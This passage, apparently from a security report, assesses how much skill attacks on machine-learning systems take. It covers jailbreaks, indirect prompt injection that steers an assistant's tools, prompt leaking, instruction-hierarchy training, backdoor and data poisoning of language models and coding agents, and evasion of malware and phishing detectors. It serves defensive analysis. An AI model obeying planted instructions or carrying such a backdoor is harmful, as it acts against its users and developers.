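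Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests that were the same as, or similar to, ones OpenAI and Anthropic had used to check their own models. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the plain requests and 25% of those with the style rules. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage refusal, it gave no on-topic answers. This suggests that what the rules said mattered, not just the extra text.

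Their other reason was mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model learns to do many things that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 could read text in a standard computer encoding, and in one version of the test it answered 34% of the harmful requests in that form. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them, so a model's extra capabilities can make it vulnerable to new attacks.

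The researchers couldn't inspect these models, which all date from 2023, and described their evidence as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for such failures "insufficiently understood" and treated the account by Wei and colleagues as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from tests that combined several kinds of attack. On this account, a model may resist each kind separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training didn't include the combination.

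### Five reasons why an attacker needs less programming

1. The attack is ordinary text. Lowd and Meek's spammer had to find out by testing which words a filter treated as harmless, because a word's meaning didn't reveal its weight. The watering-can seller can write a plain request, because developers have already trained the model to turn requests into actions.

2. The interface is open to anyone. Most chatbots accept messages from anybody with an account. An indirect attack may not require even that, because publishing a page or sending an email can be enough. The operators of a network intrusion detector, by contrast, don't let outsiders submit test inputs and read the verdicts.

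3. The model's reply shows what failed. A spam filter gives the attacker a yes or a no, which is why Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test emails. A chatbot may explain what it objects to, or answer half the question, and a person can read the reply and reword the request. This helps less with indirect attacks, because the seller doesn't see the summaries that strangers receive. They can still try the page on an assistant of their own.

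4. A working text can be copied. A gradient attack on an image usually calculates a change for that image alone, whereas the same jailbreak may work with many different requests. Wei and colleagues took several popular texts from a website where people shared jailbreaks. The best of them got on-topic answers from GPT-4 to 75% of the harmful requests. It never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, so copying saves effort only while the text suits the target.

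5. An agent already has the tools. Suppose the assistant that summarises the tomato page can also edit the user's calendar. The hidden sentence could ask for a weekly reminder to buy a watering can. Without the assistant, the seller would need to break into the user's account and work out how to add an entry. Here the developer has written the code that changes the calendar, the user has given permission, and the model only has to call it. The damage can be far worse with other tools. David C advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

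### The skill that remains

An attacker who writes no code may still need to choose words well. Perez and Ribeiro tried three short, plain-English ways of asking GPT-3 for the developer's instructions, which succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time. In tests on newer models, Ye and colleagues found that a plain command hidden in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Text that imitated a more trusted source worked 56% to 70% of the time. They used a language model to write the imitations, though, so an attacker might also be able to have a model do some of the writing.

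Knowledge of the target can matter as much. According to *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), an attacker must understand an application's context and how its conversations normally run to design an injection that blends in. Greshake and colleagues had a similar difficulty with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Instructions hidden in a software package could influence Copilot's suggestions in small examples, but were much less effective in larger programs. Copilot used undisclosed rules to choose which pieces of code the model would read, so an attacker couldn't be sure the model would read the hidden text.

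Researchers disagree about how much skill prompt leaking takes. Wallace and colleagues call it "straightforward to execute". *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025), a risk assessment of language models in education, rates its complexity as high and says that it requires "considerable skill". That rating is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it fits poorly with the assessment's own statement that an attacker can succeed by trying different instructions. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as success. An attacker may get the gist of a chatbot's instructions quite easily, but one who wants the exact text has to work out whether the model has copied it or made it up.

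Persistence can make up for some of this, especially because a model may answer the same text differently each time. However, repeated attempts are easier to notice if somebody is monitoring the system. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and advises developers to look for failed attempts to use a tool, which may reveal an attack early.

### Training models to rank their instructions

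Developers can also train a model to give more weight to some sources than others. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns, such as a web page. They still wanted the model to follow some lower-ranking instructions. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

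Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of training example. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would if given the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranking one weren't there, or to refuse if it couldn't go ahead. GPT-3.5 Turbo became more robust on all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of its training, including jailbreaks. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues thought it was "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

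OpenAI now uses four ranks: its own system instructions, the application developer's, the user's, and text from tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down the ranks, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

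In other words, each instruction narrows the model's possible responses unless it would leave none, in which case the model should ignore it. In the tomato example, the developer's instructions limit the model to short, accurate summaries, and the user's request limits it to summaries of this page. Read literally, the rule allows the seller's instruction, because a short, accurate summary can also recommend a watering can. To prevent this, the developer would have to forbid advertising or tell the model not to act on anything in a web page. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing.

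The formula describes how the model should behave, but no program applies it when somebody uses the model, so the model has to learn it in training. In Guo and colleagues' method, a second language model writes conflicting instructions, tries them on the model being trained and revises them. A short program checks whether each response followed the higher-ranking instruction. When people attacked GPT-5-Mini and adapted their attempts as they went, it resisted 88.2% of the time after this training, up from 63.8% before.

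The result also depends on which conflicts the examples cover. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples of conflicts between two goals, as opposed to conflicts between a goal and a limit on how to carry it out. Adding such examples made two smaller models follow the ranking better on a wide range of tasks that weren't in the training. An attacker who doesn't know what a training set left out may still find and exploit the gap by trying different requests.

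## Experiments on poisoning and what it costs

Poisoning takes more steps than typing a prompt into a chatbot. The attacker has to write the poison, get a developer to collect it, hope it gets past the developer's filters, and then wait until the model is finished to see whether it had any effect. Most experiments begin with the poison already in the training data, so they measure only how easily a model learns it.

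### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They played the part of a dishonest contractor hired to train a company's road-sign classifier. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, such as a yellow square, to the training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained models misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker, while their average accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than three percentage points. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

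The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After more training on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the model got 74.9% of ordinary signs right but only 61.6% of those with a sticker.

This attacker ran the whole training process and could change any setting. Gu and colleagues reported that, in a test with handwritten digits, the backdoor worked even when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. An outsider who can only post text on the web doesn't control the training process, and would have to post an enormous amount of text to make up 10% of a language model's training data.

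### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker could succeed with much less. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

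Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To test for this, the researchers sampled each model's output on 300 test openings, with and without the trigger, and measured its perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down.

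With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

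The same 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's data. The backdoor was about equally effective in both models.

Producing gibberish is simple, so the researchers also tried a behaviour that takes a little more learning. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that included poisoned text. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples only when many fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but left this for others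 to test.

### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Earlier studies had usually given the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. On that assumption, larger models trained on more text would seem harder to poison, because the attacker would need more documents. If a few hundred documents are enough at any model size, the attacker's work stays the same while the developer collects text from more pages, any of which might contain the poison.

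By contrast, the toy spam filter that set its threshold from two averages took more poisoned messages to defeat as the number of legitimate messages grew. With three legitimate messages in its training data, the spammer needed two poisoned messages scoring 9. With 300,000 legitimate messages and the same average score, the spammer would need more than 120,000, because every legitimate message pulls the average back.

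A backdoor probably escapes this dilution because the clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they include almost nothing that contradicts the poison. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text. They didn't train any model above 13 billion parameters, though, and some models have hundreds of billions.

The percentage still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on growing shares of corrupted text and measured how well they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

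Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and *a* are fitted numbers that change with the model's size and how long it has trained. To do noticeable damage, they used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors do.

### Poisoning the later stages of training

In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work hardly changed.

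They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German in more than 80% of attempts, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. According to the formula they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about a sixth. They warn that other formulas could fit just as well.

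The developer's settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. When the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, that number ranged from 20 to 90. An outsider doesn't normally know the learning rate, so they would have to plant extra examples to be confident the attack would work.

Even 10 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, can have some effect. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that attacks of this size on one type of task had an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models. The rate varied widely, exceeding 70% for 11 of the models under at least one version of the attack.

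A model can also learn a backdoor without applying it everywhere the attacker wants. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tested backdoors in coding agents and found that, at low poison rates, agents that had learned the behaviour often failed to show it in unfamiliar settings. Higher poison rates made these failures less common. An attacker who tested only on examples similar to the poisoned ones would overestimate how well the attack works.

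Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes so few examples that the attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the data. Developers often buy this data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. They note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

Attackers might also poison a model through the human ratings that developers use in training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of backdoors planted this way. A paid rater may be well placed to try this. Whether a user clicking a thumbs-up button could do the same depends on which clicks the company uses for training.

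### How long a backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They acknowledge that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks", and their smaller tests give some reason to doubt that these backdoors would last.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, at a speed that depended on how the poison was mixed in. Clean examples had a stronger effect during fine-tuning. If all the poisoned examples came first and enough clean ones followed, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero.

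They also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, longer training cut it almost to zero. But this training targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced. Similar training might work as well against a backdoor that makes a model give harmful answers, since developers already train against those, but they are less likely to have examples ready for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

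The closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used a behaviour of that sort. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

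The attack succeeded against the largest model on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters hidden in text that the agent read. Clean safety training made little difference to either figure. On requests without a trigger, the agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well on ordinary tests as agents trained without poisoned data.

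Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if any of them produced the command, so these success rates are higher than the chance of success on any one try. They argue that this is fair because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times.

The main attack also took far more poison. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that the attack still sometimes worked on their largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. However, all their models trained on the same quantity of text, so the experiment can't show whether the amount of poison or its percentage mattered.

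Other results suggest that clean training can remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of a fine-tuning set gave a success rate above 90%. It also reports that later training on clean preference data, which shows a model better and worse answers to the same request, deactivated the backdoor. The same type of training had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor. The poison went in at a different stage in each experiment and taught a different behaviour, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

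### Buying domains and timing edits

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do it.

Carlini and colleagues began with the attack that NIST describes, in which an attacker buys domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. This can work because the list may be years old when people download the dataset, and some of the domains have expired by then. They looked at ten such datasets, most of which pair images with captions, and found that an attacker could often control at least 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a widely used set of about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images.

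This kind of attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without sending anyone an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers then tested the effect on their own model. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the set) from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. They left the captions unchanged because a real attacker couldn't alter them. The poisoned data made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A separate poisoning attack made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

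Carlini and colleagues assume a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary". Their evidence supports the low cost well, but they didn't test whether an unskilled person could carry out the attack. To choose domains, an attacker has to find the expired ones in a long list, compare their prices with the number of images they hold, and pick out useful captions. The researchers wrote software for much of this. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

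Their second attack exploits the way developers obtain Wikipedia. Most use a copy that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Volunteers often reverse vandalism within minutes, but if somebody makes a false edit just before the article is copied, the edit stays in the copy even after it is reversed on the site. From public records, the researchers could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. They estimated that 6.5% of false edits timed this way would get into the copy of the English Wikipedia. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to place 250.

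Carlini and colleagues made no edits, for ethical reasons, and their estimate leaves out the limits and bans that Wikipedia would probably impose on someone who tried this thousands of times. They estimated that 63% of the non-English editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimate for one reached 25.3%.

### What the filters let through

Most training text comes from ordinary web pages, which an attacker can't buy or edit at will, but many of these pages accept comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data by inserting comments into stored copies of pages and running the results through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset.

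They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they scanned. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for format, language and quality then let 5.5% of the remaining pages through. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and assume that the attacker has software to post the comments. Most of those pages have no comment section, so only about 6,500 would accept a comment. At two minutes each, somebody who knew which pages to visit could post the comments by hand in a little over 200 hours, so programming mostly saves time here. The attacker could need to try many more pages, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and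 so didn't measure how many comments moderators or spam filters would stop. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account.

The figure of 250 also comes from a different kind of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged about 38 words. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, and gibberish rarely survives this. In Graf and colleagues' tests, random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, the trigger in another type of poison in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%.

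Biased text had a clear effect on raw models, but the effect faded with fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. After clean fine-tuning, the figure was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model.

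An attacker therefore needs poison that survives both the filters and the later training. Gibberish documents plant backdoors well but are easy to remove before training begins. Plain claims pass the filters more often but had little effect on the finished models. The poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues was also ordinary prose, so it might do better at both passing the filters and affecting the finished model. But they added it to text that others had already filtered, so nobody knows how much of it would have passed the filters.

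Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters the comments had to pass, but survival didn't improve significantly. Poisoning through advertisements failed because web crawlers didn't pick up the advertisers' text.

### Documents that a model only looks up

Some applications search a collection of documents for each question and add the best matches to the model's input. An attacker who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the answers without altering the training data. Researchers also call this poisoning, although the model's parameters stay the same. It works more like indirect prompt injection, except that the planted text can be a false statement instead of an instruction.

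*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, reports that an attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG, produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. The documents have to resemble the question closely enough for the search to select them. They affect only the questions the attacker has prepared for, so changing the answers to 100 questions would take 500 documents.

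The attacker also needs permission to add documents to the collection, unless it takes them from the open web. Any employee might be able to add a page to a company's internal wiki, but a stranger might have to break in first.

### The skill each step takes

Nobody has measured how much skill these attacks need by having people with different levels of expertise try them. The skill grades below are therefore judgements based on what the researchers had to do, and they use the Common Criteria levels. They apply only to repeating a published attack, since inventing one took experts in every case.

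| Route | Writing the poison | Getting it collected | Surviving filters | Confirming the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | Proficient | Proficient, plus about $60 | Layman, unless downloaders check for changed files | Expert |
| Timed Wikipedia edits | Layman for a false claim | Proficient | Mostly luck and persistence | Expert |
| Web comments | Layman for a false claim | Layman with great patience, or proficient with software | Mostly luck and volume | Expert |
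| Fine-tuning data | Layman with examples to copy | Mainly a matter of access | Depends on who reviews the data | Layman, if the finished model is public |
| Documents for retrieval | Layman to proficient | Layman with permission to add documents | Depends on who reviews the documents | Layman |

Writing the poison is often the easiest step. Graf and colleagues wrote their claims about companies by hand, which anyone who can write a product review could do. The agent backdoor took much more work. Hu and colleagues used a language model to produce documents on 10,000 topics in dozens of styles, and they had to work out which type of document would still affect the model after someone else had trained it for months. An attacker can use a language model to write the documents, but still needs to know what kind to ask for.

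Someone who has planted a document for retrieval can easily check the same day whether it worked, by asking a question the document was meant to affect. Someone who has poisoned web pages may wait many months for a new model. Typing the trigger into that model takes no skill, but if nothing happens, the attacker can't tell whether a crawler missed the pages, a filter removed them or later training erased the backdoor.

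The table gives "expert" for the first three routes because an attacker has to train a model on the poison to find out beforehand whether it works. Graf and colleagues' largest training run took about nine hours on four servers of Nvidia H100 chips, for a model far smaller than any leading chatbot. A test on a small model can also mislead. Hu and colleagues' file-path attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests with their smallest model and 92.7% with their largest, whereas the claims in Graf and colleagues' experiments had a weaker effect on larger models after fine-tuning.

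## Experiments on evading classifiers with calculated and simple changes

Evasion does not require the slowest steps of poisoning, and the attacker can sometimes see within seconds whether a change worked. In many published experiments, the attacker calculates the change from a model's gradients. In others, the attacker makes a change that anyone might think of after reading a little about how the classifier works. These experiments are better evidence of how much skill evasion takes.

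### From photographs to road signs

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, published the fast gradient sign method soon afterwards. They attacked models they had trained themselves, so they knew every parameter and didn't need to query anyone else's system, but they had to program both the training and the attack. The attack caused a 99% error rate on handwritten digits, which shows how fragile a model can be when the attacker knows its parameters and can program the attack.

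Those images also went into the model as exact pixel values, but an attacker can't edit the pixels of a road sign. The attacker has to print something and fix it to the sign, which a car's camera captures from changing distances and angles, in changing light. Very faint changes would be lost in printing, so the attacker needs larger marks, in a pattern that works across many views of the sign.

Gu and colleagues' yellow Post-it note needed no such calculation, because they had trained the classifier to react to it. An attacker who hasn't poisoned the training data has to find a pattern that the model already misclassifies. This requires a copy of the model or a surrogate, a program that simulates different views of the sign, and tests with a real camera. Somebody who only wants the car to miss the sign could cover it with a bin bag, but they can't choose what the car detects instead, and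 human drivers will notice.

### Thirteen bytes in an email attachment

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a calculated attack that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tried on Gmail's malware detection. After a quick search of an attachment for known malware, Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help identify the file type, so that it can send a PDF, for example, to a scanner that specialises in PDFs. The researchers tried to make Magika mistake one type for another, which would send the malware to the wrong scanner.

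The researchers had white-box access because Google had published Magika as open-source software and Gmail used the same parameters. They confirmed that the parameters matched by sending several test files through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission. This access let them calculate gradients on their own computers.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. At each step, the attack finds the bytes with the largest gradients, tries different values for them, and keeps the change that most increases Magika's error. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90% of the test files. Some of those files might no longer open, so the researchers repeated the attack on seven common formats and changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments. They then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more bytes they succeeded every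 time.

The small number of byte changes shows how fragile Magika was, but not how hard the attack is. The researchers point out that nobody looks at malware's bytes, so its author can change thousands of them as long as the program still runs. They later helped Google build a more resistant version for Gmail, but even that version could fail when they changed many bytes at random. An attacker might therefore manage without gradients, but would still have to know which bytes can be changed without breaking the program.

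Getting past Magika is also only part of getting past Gmail. To test Gmail as a whole, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect. They altered it to fool simpler file-type checks as well as Magika, and removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on a Linux computer. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending. The 90% success rate applies only to Magika, and the evidence against Gmail as a whole is this one delivery.

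The published parameters made the attack much easier. With them, changing 10 bytes worked about 90% of the time. When the researchers instead attacked a copy of Magika that they had trained themselves and applied the result to the real model, the same number of changes worked 35% of the time. They could raise that rate by training many more copies, but they had collected 20 million files to do so.

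The attack needed knowledge of gradients, file formats and malware. The researchers note that people who can write effective malware often can't construct adversarial examples, which puts the attack near the "multiple expert" level of the Common Criteria scale. They withheld their code so that criminals couldn't reuse it.

### A dozen lines of code against phishing detectors

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to collect passwords or card numbers. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) argue in *SpacePhish* that a phisher has little reason to calculate which changes would evade a detector. Most phishing attempts fail, and a page that evades detection is useless once somebody adds it to a blocklist. They cite an earlier attack on Google's phishing filter that took more than 24 hours of constant queries, which is a lot of effort for a page that may last a few days.

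Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker who guesses that the detector considers the length of the web address and the balance between links within the site and links to other sites. The attacker knows nothing else about the model and never queries it. They can shorten the address with a public link-shortening service, edit the page's code to change the apparent balance of links, or do both. According to the researchers, these attacks take as little as a dozen lines of simple code.

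To test them, the researchers built 18 detectors from two collections of web pages, three learning methods and three sets of features (the address, the page's code, or both). They repeated the experiment 50 times with different random samples, each time altering 100 phishing pages that their best detector had caught.

The summary figure is a 3–10% drop in detection, but the results varied much more than that. Among detectors that used both sets of features, the simplest kind, logistic regression, caught 86% of the pages in one collection before the edits and 36% after both edits. The random forest and the neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other collection, the edits had a small effect on the neural network and no measurable effect on the random forest (*p* = 0.22, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time).

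A fall in detection from 95% to 80% matters to someone who puts up pages in bulk, because out of 1,000 pages, 200 would get through instead of 50.

The edits could also make pages easier to detect. One detector that looked only at addresses caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of those with shortened addresses. A phisher who can't query the detector has no way of knowing this.

Simple edits also fail completely if the detector ignores the feature they change. Changes to a page's code had no effect on detectors that used only the address. But those detectors could be poor even at catching ordinary phishing pages. On one collection, a random forest caught 97% of these pages when it used features from both the address and the code, but only 45% when it used the address alone.

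Apruzzese and colleagues also tried nine stronger attacks. Three assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the detector calculated its features, and the other six assumed that the attacker could change those features inside the detector. The most damaging attacks altered the features just before the model received them, but a phisher would first have to break into the system, which takes skill in ordinary hacking.

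### Hiding the logo for two seconds

Other detectors check a page's appearance. They take a screenshot, compare the logo or the whole page with those of well-known brands, and raise an alarm if, for example, the page looks like PayPal's but its address doesn't belong to PayPal. If nothing matches, they treat the page as harmless.

Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can’t recognize (yet)*, exploited the timing of the screenshot that a phishing detector takes of a page. In the few papers that report a time, the detector takes it about two seconds after the page starts to load. A phisher can use a short script to make the logo appear gradually, from top to bottom or from blurred to sharp, so that it is incomplete in the screenshot. The phisher needs to know roughly when the screenshot is taken but doesn't need machine learning or queries to the detector.

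Researchers tested four detectors on screenshots of 24 real phishing pages with parts hidden or blurred. When the screenshot showed none of the logo or only its top quarter, all 24 pages got past two of the three detectors that rely on logos. The third, which uses a language model, missed about 70% of the pages it would otherwise have caught. Blurring worked less well, succeeding at most 62% of the time when only the logo was blurred. The fourth detector compares whole pages, and hiding the logo made it slightly better at catching them. Hiding parts of the background had a success rate of up to 20% against it.

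The 100% result comes from a small sample of 24 pages. It also assumes that the phisher gets the timing right, because the researchers took screenshots at every stage of the logo's appearance. The detector they used to select their sample caught only 125 of the 991 phishing pages they started with. The others imitated brands that weren't on its list or were too recent for it to recognise. A phisher could therefore often have evaded that detector without the trick, by choosing a less famous brand.

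### Whether people notice the changes

A phishing page that gets past the software still has to deceive a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people in the United States. Half judged a mix of legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages and altered phishing pages, some of which the researchers had changed to get past a detector they had built. All the participants knew the study was about phishing.

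People recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 85% of those with added spelling mistakes. Extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background made no statistically significant difference, with people recognising 50–56% of those pages. People who recognised an altered page seldom mentioned the alteration. Only 3 of the 89 analysed comments on pages with new backgrounds referred to the background.

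A phisher who adds typing errors to fool the software would therefore lose many potential victims. Avoiding that mistake takes some judgement about what people notice, but no technical skill.

In the delayed-logo study, Yuan and colleagues also warned 247 participants that phishers may tamper with how a page loads, then showed them videos of altered pages. Participants said they would trust or somewhat trust the page in 72% of cases. The figure fell to 57% when both the logo and the background appeared gradually, with blurring, over five seconds. Every page in this part was altered, so the result can't show how much the delay itself reduced trust. Before the warning, participants had compared normal and delayed versions of the same pages, and they seemed to start noticing the delay when loading took about four seconds. A phisher would therefore have about two seconds after the screenshot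 before people become suspicious.

### What ready-made toolkits supply

Like those for poisoning, the skill grades below are estimates on the Common Criteria scale. Here they refer to the skill needed to carry out each attack without the researchers' own code.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What they program | Queries | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | Every parameter | Training and a gradient attack | None to an outside system | Up to 99% error on a simple model | Expert |
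| Gmail's file-type model | Every parameter, and the file formats | A gradient attack that keeps files working | Several, to confirm the version | 90% with 13 bytes changed | Multiple expert |
| Cheap edits to phishing pages | Two features, by guesswork | About a dozen lines, or none to shorten an address | None | From no measurable effect to a fall from 86% to 36% | Layman to proficient |
| Delayed logo | Roughly when the detector takes its screenshot | A short script | None | 24 of 24 pages past two detectors | Proficient in web design |

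Toolkits reduce the programming needed in the first two rows. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a free Python library of published attacks and defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* used it to run the fast gradient sign method and two iterative versions of it against about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector. The user of such a library writes a short program that supplies a model and some inputs, chooses an attack and sets the size of the change. The library then calculates the gradients and alters the inputs.

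The attacker still has to obtain the target's parameters or train a surrogate, and then turn the altered numbers back into a file that runs or a page that loads. In the intrusion-detector experiments, the researchers assumed an attacker who knew the whole model and could set its features directly, an assumption they call "intentionally generous".

Other tools help with some of the remaining work. The Gmail study used a program called Mitra to find bytes that could be changed safely in 40 file formats. A language model that writes code could probably produce the short program that a toolkit requires. With this help, a proficient person may be able to carry out attacks that once required an expert. A layman would gain less because they would still have to recognise what was missing when an attack failed.

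### Why intrusion detectors are harder to evade

Network intrusion detectors are the sceptics' best example, because outsiders can't query them or set their features freely. The two papers that argue this are by the same two researchers at Carleton University, so neither independently supports the other.

Suppose a detector uses the size of the largest packet (a small unit of data) in a connection, the average packet size and the total amount of data. An attacker who enlarges one packet to change the first feature may also change the other two. The change must also persist after the features are extracted and then prepared for the model. A gradient attack that sets each feature separately may produce a list of numbers that no real traffic could match.

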